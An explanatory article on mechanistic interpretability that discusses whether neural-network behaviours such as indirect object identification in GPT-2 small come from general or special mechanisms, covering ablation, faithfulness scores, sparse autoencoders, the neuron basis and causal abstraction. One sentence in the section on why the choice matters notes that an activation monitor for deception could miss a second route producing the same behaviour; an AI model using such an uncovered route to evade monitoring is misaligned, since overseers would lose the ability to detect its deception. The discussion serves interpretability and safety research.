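# Choosing Between General and Special Mechanisms When Explaining Neural Networks

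## What it means to call a mechanism general or special

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by the computations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are right. Nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows, so researchers have to work them out by studying its internal computations. They usually begin with a single *behaviour*, a regular relation between inputs and outputs, which in practice they define with a dataset and a score. They then look for the *mechanism*, the computation that produces the behaviour. One computation may cover every input in the dataset, or several may each cover a part, and it can be hard to tell which.

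Indirect object identification (IOI) is one of the most studied behaviours in the field. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model (a network that predicts how a text continues) should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

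That score doesn't show how the model chooses the name. If the first two names are swapped, so that the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the answer is still "Mary", although Mary now comes second. A single rule, such as "give the name that occurs only once", would cover both orders, but so would two narrower rules, one for each order. The same question arises for passive sentences and sentences with three people.

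### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced a description in which each token position has a *residual stream*, a running sum that starts as the token's vector and to which every layer adds its output. Later layers can read whatever earlier layers wrote to the stream, so it works as a shared channel, though it does no computing itself.

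*Attention heads* and *MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks* do the reading and writing. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head determines which earlier tokens to read from and, separately, what to copy from them. MLP blocks work on one position at a time. They consist of *neurons*, units that each compute a weighted sum and pass it through a nonlinear function. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. A *component* is either a single head or a whole MLP block.

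After the last layer, the model converts the stream into *logits*, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. The usual measure of performance on IOI is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

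### Circuits, features and interventions

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI has 26 attention heads, and its main path has three steps. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. At the final word, other heads read that record and write a signal that turns attention away from "John". A last group, the name movers, then attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

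*Activations* are the values that a part of the network produces on a particular input. A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for a property of the input, such as "this name has occurred before".

To find out whether a part matters, researchers change its activation and watch the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the standard procedure. For IOI it goes like this:

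1. Take two sentences that differ in one respect, say the example above and a copy in which Mary does the giving, so that the right answer becomes "John".
2. Run the network on the copy and save the activation of one head.
3. Run it on the original sentence, but overwrite that head's activation with the saved one.
4. See how far the logits have moved from "Mary" towards "John".

*Activation patching* replaces an attention head's output in one run with its output from a run on another sentence, here one with a different giver and recipient. If the model's answer changes to match the other sentence, the head carries information about who is giving to whom. Patching a head that only detects that the sentence is in English won't change the answer, because the head's output is the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result holds only for the kinds of sentence tested,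 so a claim of generality needs tests on more than one kind.

*Ablation* removes a part's contribution. It comes in three kinds, and the choice between them can change what researchers conclude about a circuit. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, but the part may never take that value, and later layers may rely on its usual level. Mean ablation substitutes the average over a set of inputs, which keeps what those inputs have in common and removes what varies. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice. Resampling ablation substitutes the part's value on another input, as patching does, so the part takes a value it could actually have.

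Ablation also gives a way to score a whole circuit. Keep the circuit, ablate everything outside it, and ask how much of the behaviour survives. The answer is the circuit's *faithfulness*. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a formula that is now common:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the score, usually the logit difference. G is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Subtracting m(∅) removes the part of the circuit's score that the fully ablated network would get anyway.

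In an invented example, the full network favours "Mary" by 4.0. With everything ablated, using values from sentences whose answer is "John", the network favours the wrong name and scores −1.0. The circuit alone scores 3.0. Then f = (3.0 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers four fifths of the difference between the fully ablated network's score and the full network's. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network on this score. The value is above 1 when the circuit scores higher than the full network, and below 0 when it scores lower than the fully ablated one. Older work often omits the ablated baseline. Wang and colleagues compared the two logit differences directly and found that their circuit's was 87% of the full model's.

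### General and special

A *general mechanism* is one computation that produces the behaviour across its whole range of inputs. A *special mechanism* produces it on only some of those inputs. Both definitions depend on the range, so a claim of generality is hard to check unless it states the range. For example, a mechanism found by testing only sentences in which the answer comes first may be general for that dataset but special once sentences with the other order are included.

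A second computation counts as special only if it is confined to some of the inputs. Being a backup is not enough. For example, when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

GPT-2 small probably uses a mixture of general and special mechanisms for IOI. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence, recording which signals cause each head to attend where it does, and then grouped the circuits by similarity. They varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings. The circuits fell cleanly into two groups by name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. The two groups shared many signals and one of the main name movers, head 9 in layer 9 (heads and layers are both numbered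 from 0), but that head received very different inputs in each group. When the answer was the second name, four earlier heads tagged it with a feature that the researchers' automatic labelling described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer was the first name, that tag was no use, and the head relied on vaguer cues about parallel structure.

On this evidence, the copying step looks general, and the step that picks out the name looks at least partly special. The labels deserve some caution because a language model wrote them, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The split between the two groups doesn't depend on the labels, but it is a split between signals, and different signals could in principle serve the same computation.

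### Two questions that are easy to confuse with this one

Whether a mechanism is general or special doesn't depend on how much detail an account of it gives. "GPT-2 small gives the name that occurs once" is abstract and a diagram of 26 heads is detailed, but both describe a single mechanism for all the sentences. A special mechanism can also be described in detail. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that mechanisms nest inside one another, in networks as in living things. They add that no single level of description is the true one, and that the best level depends on what the explanation is for.

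A comparison between a general and a special account is fair only if both describe the network at the same level of detail. "It finds the indirect object" covers every indirect object identification (IOI) sentence simply because it is so vague, and it would still be true if the network used a dozen unrelated tricks. A complete list of activations will differ between any two sentences, even if the network handles both the same way.

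Whether a mechanism is general is a separate question from whether other networks have it, which researchers call *universality*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak version of universality, in which separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. They find the weak version better supported. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) provides some evidence on IOI. It compares six models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and reports that their internal activity lines up better than chance, with a leading correlation that averages 0.65 across pairs of models, against 0.29 after shuffling the sentences. This resemblance doesn't show that the models' mechanisms are general, because all six could use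 the same set of special mechanisms.

Different networks can divide up the same task differently. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size to GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues found that circuits grouped by wording rather than by name order. Finding that one network treats two kinds of sentence alike is therefore only weak evidence that another network does.

### Two ways to be wrong

*Wrong merging* is reporting one mechanism where the network uses several. The usual workflow makes this mistake easy. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) observe in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that standard methods score every connection on every example, average the scores over the dataset, and return one circuit, without checking whether the examples belong together. When they deliberately mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, the method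 still returned a single circuit, and it was about as faithful on each task as a circuit made for that task alone. High faithfulness therefore does not rule out wrong merging.

*Wrong splitting* is reporting several mechanisms where the network uses one. It tends to happen when an analyst runs the search separately on different inputs and assumes that a difference between the resulting circuits means a difference in mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran separate searches on a simple copying task with common and with rare tokens. The resulting circuits had different connections, but the researchers found no reliable sign that they computed different things.

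What would tell the two situations apart? The rival accounts lead to different expectations in four places:

| Evidence | One general mechanism | Several special mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer between kinds of input | A circuit from one kind of sentence stays faithful on the others | A circuit from one kind loses faithfulness on the others |
| Selective damage | Ablating the circuit hurts all kinds about equally | Ablating one circuit hurts its own kind and largely spares the rest |
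| Shared parts | Circuits from different kinds have most parts and connections in common | Circuits from different kinds have few in common beyond all-purpose parts |
| Errors on unusual inputs | Mistakes appear wherever the one rule gives the wrong answer | Mistakes appear where an input fits none of the familiar kinds, or sets off the wrong mechanism |

These are expectations for clean cases, and real results are often less tidy. Shared components alone are weak evidence of a general mechanism, because some components contribute to almost every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five language models. With one standard method, the circuits for two different tasks shared on average more than half of their combined components, mostly MLP blocks, even though tasks such as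 addition and IOI are clearly different behaviours.

IOI also shows that unusual inputs can be both informative and misleading. If GPT-2 small works by striking out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice, as when "Mary felt tired" comes between the two halves of the sentence. Wang and colleagues found that the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra mention of John instead of Mary did no harm, so the added length did not cause the errors. But a model with only the strike-out rule would have no basis for choosing between two repeated names, and GPT-2 small still chose correctly in about three cases out of four, so the rule explains only part of its behavior and something else helps.

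Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the 26-head circuit itself on sentences of this sort. They expected it to fail, but it beat the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. A third mention of Mary widened the gap to 3.17 against 1.23. The test itself produced this apparent generality, because ablating everything outside the circuit cut off every repeated name except "John" from the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit was almost bound to suppress the right name. When they searched for circuits on the new sentences, they recovered all the original heads, with 92% overlap in connections for the doubled name and 85% for the tripled one. This favours one mechanism with some extra inputs over a separate mechanism for the unusual cases, subject to the caveat just given about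 shared parts.

### Why the choice matters

The choice between a general and a special mechanism affects how safely an explanation can be used to predict, edit or monitor a network. Someone who credits a network with a general mechanism will expect it to behave the same way on sentences nobody has tried, but it may not if several special mechanisms have been mistaken for one. Editing one special mechanism also leaves the others running, so an unwanted behaviour can disappear from the test set and persist elsewhere. Conversely, an editor who thinks a circuit belongs to one task may damage many tasks by changing it. In the experiments of Li and Subramani, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit when one method was used to find the circuits, and by 5.4 points more when another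 was used. A developer who monitors activations for signs of, say, deception may miss it if the network can produce the same behaviour by a second route that the monitor does not cover. Barez and colleagues list this among the standing limits of the field, since an analysis can identify a computation that contributes to a behaviour and still miss others that produce it.

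## Choosing the parts an explanation names

Every explanation of a network names parts, and researchers usually decide how large those parts are before they look for a mechanism. The parts can be components, single neurons, or features that a second network extracts from the activations. Large parts tend to matter on almost every input and small parts on only a few, so the same behaviour in the same network can look general or special depending on the parts chosen.

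### The same tasks in components and in neurons

Li and Subramani compared circuits across tasks at both sizes. The tasks were addition, IOI, true-or-false logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions, one harder than the other. The five models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, have between 2.6 and 4 billion weights.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked every part and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. Patching hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of each patch. They multiplied the change in a part's activation between two inputs by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to a small change in that activation. One version, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several steps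 between the two inputs. The other, RelP (relevance patching), computes a modified gradient in a single pass. A task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of its example circuits.

They measured the following:

- *Reuse* is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over examples. If 17 of an example's 20 parts are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 85%.
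- *Necessity* is (a_random − a_circuit) / a_intact. Here a_circuit is the accuracy after zero ablation of the task's circuit, a_random is the accuracy after zero ablation of an equally large random set from outside it, and a_intact is the accuracy of the unaltered model.
- The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is missing, minus the average it loses when one of the other five tasks' circuits is missing.

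| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Mean necessity, RelP | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

An analyst who looked only at components would conclude that one mechanism handles all the examples of a task. But the specificity gap is so small that the same evidence would support one mechanism for all six tasks. An analyst who looked only at neurons would find damage specific to the task, but would see almost as many mechanisms as examples, because hardly any of the neurons in one example's circuit recur in half of the others.

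Part of the contrast comes from how many parts there are to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a 10% circuit has room for 24. EAP-IG fills nearly all of those places with MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of them. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, whatever the tasks are. The Gemma 2 circuits for logic and IOI are identical. The same model has 239,616 neurons, so two neuron circuits can easily have nothing in common.

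The scoring method matters too. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP produced circuits that shared only 23% of their combined components, less than the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. The type of ablation made little difference. When Li and Subramani ablated with averages instead of zeros, the EAP-IG specificity gap rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points for components and from 29.4 to 36.1 for neurons.

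There were exceptions at both sizes. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Some components were also specific to one task. Ablating the components that were in addition's circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, but 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

### What the shared components do

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani looked at where these heads attend. Head 10 in layer 4 sends about three quarters of its attention to the marker that opens the text, which heads often attend to when nothing else is relevant. Head 18 in layer 15 attends to the tokens that matter for the task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI. Head 21 in layer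 9 divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

Li and Subramani point out that this reuse may be a real property of models rather than a fault of the method. Training could favour general-purpose operations that many behaviours use, and such operations might help a model handle new situations. Head 18 fits this explanation well. If the reuse is real, the shared core would deserve study in its own right.

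The MLP blocks are harder to interpret. Each one in Llama-3.2-3B holds 8,192 neurons, and ablating a block removes them all. A block could matter to every task because it performs one operation that every task needs, or because different neurons inside it serve different tasks. The second explanation seems more likely, because neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions.

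### Sparse autoencoders

Components were too coarse for many purposes, and for years most researchers thought neurons were too muddled. Many neurons appear *polysemantic*, meaning that they fire on several unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the rest. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation and that superposition is only one possible cause of it.

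If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. The most popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a simple network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active parts at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and save its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after layer 8. Each activation is a vector x.
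2. Pass x through an encoder, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). The result f is usually much longer than x, and the function σ leaves most of its entries at zero.
3. Rebuild the activation with a decoder, x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. This is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each entry of f.
4. Adjust the encoder and decoder to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f) as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty on having many active entries, and λ sets its weight.
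5. Read the texts on which each entry is active, and describe what they have in common.

Researchers then treat each entry, with its direction, as a feature. The full set of directions is the *dictionary*, and the researcher chooses its size.

That setting affects how general the features look. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary breaks one broad feature into several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, which split in a larger dictionary into three features for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Two researchers studying the same model and text could report one general feature or three special ones, depending on the dictionary size they chose.

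Larger SAEs also contain features that smaller ones lack. To distinguish these from features that repeat what a smaller SAE already represents, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error fell if the feature added information and rose if the smaller SAE already represented that information. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and found both kinds of feature in the larger ones, which means the smaller ones were incomplete.

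They also found features that combine several simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty in step 4 favours the larger dictionary, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. An analyst might then report separate mechanisms for blue squares and red squares when the network has neither.

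Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. A feature for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. They conclude that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce such a set, and they aren't sure that one exists.

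### Feature absorption

In *feature absorption*, a broad feature stops firing where a narrow one takes over, again because of the penalty on active entries. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for European cities and another for Paris. On the word "Vienna", only the city feature fires. On "Paris", both should fire, which uses two active entries. Training can reduce this to one by adding the city direction to the Paris feature's direction, so that the Paris feature reconstructs the whole activation alone. The city feature then fires on every European city except Paris.

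The SAE's city feature now has an exception for Paris, even though the network itself hasn't changed. If an analyst ablates the feature and the model still treats Paris as a city, the result looks like evidence of a special mechanism for Paris. Inferring one would be wrong splitting, caused by the SAE. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem, and Li and Subramani cite it among their reasons for caution about circuits made of SAE features.

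The simplest precaution against splitting is to repeat the analysis with dictionaries of several sizes, as Leask and colleagues recommend. Li and Subramani did this for Gemma 2 2B. With about 16,000 features per layer, average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and more than 90% for components. Damage was about as task-specific as with neurons. If splitting had caused the low reuse, a larger dictionary should have lowered it further. With about 65,000 features per layer, reuse stayed the same on IOI and the colour questions and fell slightly on addition, so splitting is probably not the main reason for the low reuse.

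Another remedy is to let a feature have several dimensions. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a rabbit feature in a vision model that spans a few dimensions, with the ears and face at different places in that space. Such features reportedly avoid some faults of SAEs, but an interview is weak evidence, and the claim needs to be tested directly on feature splitting and absorption.

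A general mechanism can also show low reuse, and IOI illustrates how. Li and Subramani ablated the 256 SAE features that appeared in at least half of the IOI examples, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. The mechanism could still be general, because a rule such as "give the name that occurs only once" has to carry "Mary" in one sentence and "Frodo" in another. Units fine enough to stand for single names will differ between sentences even when the rule is the same.

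### Scoring a description

A feature is useful in an explanation only if someone can say what it stands for. Researchers or language models usually read the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and write a short description. To score the description, they give it to another model and have it predict which texts the feature will fire on.

*Precision* and *recall* measure how well the description fits. Precision is the share of texts matching the description on which the feature fires. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the description covers. Low recall means the description is too narrow, and low precision means it is too broad.

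In an invented example, a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 passages. Nearly all of the 100 are about pets, and the 20 that activate it most strongly are all about dogs. The table compares three descriptions of the feature. Its last column gives the accuracy on a common kind of test, in which the judge sees equal numbers of passages where the feature fires and random passages where it doesn't.

| Description | Passages that match | Matches that fire | Precision | Recall | Top 20 explained | Accuracy against random text |
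|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 60 | 60 | 100% | 60% | 20 | 80% |
| Pets | 110 | 95 | 86% | 95% | 20 | 97% |
| Animals | 500 | 100 | 20% | 100% | 20 | 98% |

A check on the top 20 passages can't distinguish between the three descriptions. "Dogs" makes the feature look more special than it is and "animals" makes it look more general, but both get perfect scores. Adding random passages shows that "dogs" is too narrow but not that "animals" is too broad, because only about 4% of the passages where the feature is inactive mention an animal. "Animals" even scores slightly higher than the best description. To detect that it is too broad, the test needs near misses, in this case passages about wild animals.

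In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. From a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire, but that figure is for random text, so some of the descriptions could still be much too broad. A harder test asked a model to simulate the neuron token by token. Where the neuron fires strongly, the simulation recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This confirms that the descriptions identify something that makes the neurons fire strongly, but it doesn't show what the weaker firings represent.

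A better score can also hide a fault in the dictionary. The explanation "European cities" loses precision on the absorbed city feature because the feature doesn't fire on passages about Paris. Adding "except Paris" would raise the score, but the exception comes from the SAE, and a reader could easily mistake it for a fact about the model.

### The return to neurons

These difficulties with dictionaries made neurons attractive again. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the output of an MLP block, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. They measured each neuron before that step. On subject-verb agreement (for instance, choosing "are" after "The parents") in Llama 3.1 8B, this made circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP as the scoring method, about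 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, so neurons performed as well as SAE features.

Li and Subramani found feature circuits about ten times smaller than neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B, averaging 226 units against 2,242. Some of that difference comes from how they selected units. They took the top 10% of all neurons but only the top 10% of the features that differed between the two inputs, a much smaller pool. Still, the 226 features did comparable damage, so the dictionary gave a shorter description on this model.

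Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, made a much bolder case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He had helped to find the classic examples of polysemanticity and now thinks that he and others misread them. The best known is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now says that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. On this reading, the neuron has a single general job that nobody had recognised, rather than two unrelated special ones.

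Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (each neuron has two, one for each sign of its activation) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. When a neuron seems to mix meanings, he suggests that it usually began with one meaning and expanded from it, which he calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up firing on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

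These percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. He also acknowledges that the numbers depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people around Trump. A strict judge would count these as separate jobs and a lenient one would not, so the choice between general and special depends on how one defines a job.

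In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) addressed part of this problem by looking at neurons' effects on the output. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, and they read off which words that contribution favours. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. The neuron therefore has a single role when classified by its output, although its inputs suggest two.

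In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare. Facts were still spread out, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons mostly stood for related concepts.

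Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's firings into *modes* according to which neurons drive it and which use its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This grouping helps distinguish general from special mechanisms more directly than any comparison of texts, because it tests whether the same computation is taking place.

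### How far the case for neurons goes

Tigges and colleagues also reported that they could ablate the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks with only a 2.9% rise in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed on each token fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. An explanation that has to name thousands of neurons for every token won't be short, even if each neuron is readable.

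Other critics doubt that the new work changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. That could be true even if neurons are readable, because knowing what each neuron stands for is far from knowing how they work together. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image model, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. That result may not carry over to modern models. Cammarata says that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were readable until newer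 architectures made the layer readable, with no change in model size or training data.

If the case holds up, the most direct gain is that researchers no longer have to choose a dictionary size. Two teams studying the same model would start from the same units, and neither would have to wonder whether an SAE had split, combined or absorbed a feature. Neurons still become more specialised as networks grow. In Cammarata's retrained vision models, a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. But those are two different networks, whereas feature splitting can happen when two dictionaries describe the same network.

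Using neurons also has practical benefits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models, with no extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

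Individual neurons won't show whether a mechanism is general, because so few of them recur between examples of a task. Researchers would have to group them by what they do. Arora and colleagues did this for questions that require a model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, such as the move from city to state, and adjusting those sets changed the answer. The city-to-state mechanism would then be general if the same set carried out that step for every city, even if different neurons in the set fired for Dallas and for Chicago.

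Neurons are also only part of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks near full capacity compress features in the residual stream, where the need for space is greater, but not in the neurons. On that view, researchers would still need something like a dictionary for the residual stream. Attention heads also need separate treatment. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small consists entirely of heads, so a description of that model's neurons would leave it out.

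## Testing an explanation by changing the network's activations

Once researchers have chosen the parts that an explanation names, they need evidence that those parts produce the behaviour. A *necessity* test ablates the parts and checks whether the behaviour breaks down. A *sufficiency* test ablates everything else and checks whether the behaviour survives, which is what a faithfulness score measures. An *interchange intervention* is activation patching in which the researcher works out beforehand exactly what the new output should be. It can often reveal that parts which pass the first two tests don't play the role the researcher has in mind.

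### A worked example

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network computes x + y at one location, L1, keeps z at another, L2, and then adds the two. A second network could be just as accurate but hold x at L1 and y + z at L2. The table shows each network's output for the input (1, 2, 3).

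| Test | L1 holds x + y, L2 holds z | L1 holds x, L2 holds y + z |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 6 | 6 |
| Necessity: set L1 to zero | 3 | 5 |
| Sufficiency: ablate everything off the path through L1 and L2 | 6 | 6 |
| Interchange: copy L1 from (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 9 |
| Scrubbing: copy L1 from (3, 0, 8) and L2 from (9, 5, 3) | 6 | 11 |

Setting L1 to zero spoils the answer in both networks, and the path through L1 and L2 is enough for the right answer in both. A researcher who stopped there would accept the hypothesis for the rival network too. The interchange intervention separates them:

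1. Run the hypothesised algorithm on (4, 5, 6) and note that x + y is 9.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but put 9 in place of x + y. The algorithm now gives 9 + 3 = 12, which is the prediction.
3. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save its activation at L1.
4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrite L1 with the saved activation, and see whether the output is 12.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the outputs match for every possible swap, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, which means that each of the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network and changing either one has the same effect on the output. A network can answer every input correctly and still not meet this condition. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny logic network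 that is right on all four of its possible inputs. Two internal variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs allow 32 swaps, and six of them gave the wrong result, so the interchange intervention accuracy was 81.25%.

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses swaps that should leave the output alone. If a part only detects whether the input is even, to take an example from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), its activation on any other even input should do just as well. For the adding network, the steps are:

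1. Start with (1, 2, 3), whose answer is 6.
2. Under the hypothesis, only x + y matters at L1. Pick a random input with the same sum, such as (3, 0, 8), and copy its activation at L1.
3. Only z matters at L2. Pick a random input with the same z, such as (9, 5, 3), and copy its activation at L2.
4. Work backwards through the network in the same way. Wherever the hypothesis treats a connection as irrelevant, such as the one from z to L1, use a value from any input at all.
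5. Repeat for many inputs and measure how much worse the network performs.

In the rival network, steps 2 and 3 alone put 3 at L1 and 5 + 3 = 8 at L2, so the output is 11 and the hypothesis fails. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) classes scrubbing as an unusually thorough sufficiency test because it intervenes on every connection, including those inside the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of these methods and scrubbing as the most permissive. One possible reason, suggested by the adding network, is that scrubbing only checks that certain changes make no difference, while interchange interventions also check that other changes have the predicted effect.

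### Ablation and its controls

Ablating a part of the network and measuring how far the score falls is the easiest test to run, but also the easiest to misread. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, sets three conditions for trusting the result. The code must remove what the researcher thinks it removes. The score must have room to fall, since accuracy that is already at the floor can't fall further. And ablating the head must lower the score more than ablating comparable heads does, on data not used to choose the head. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe a further condition called *minimality*, which means that removing any single part of a circuit should make the circuit perform worse.

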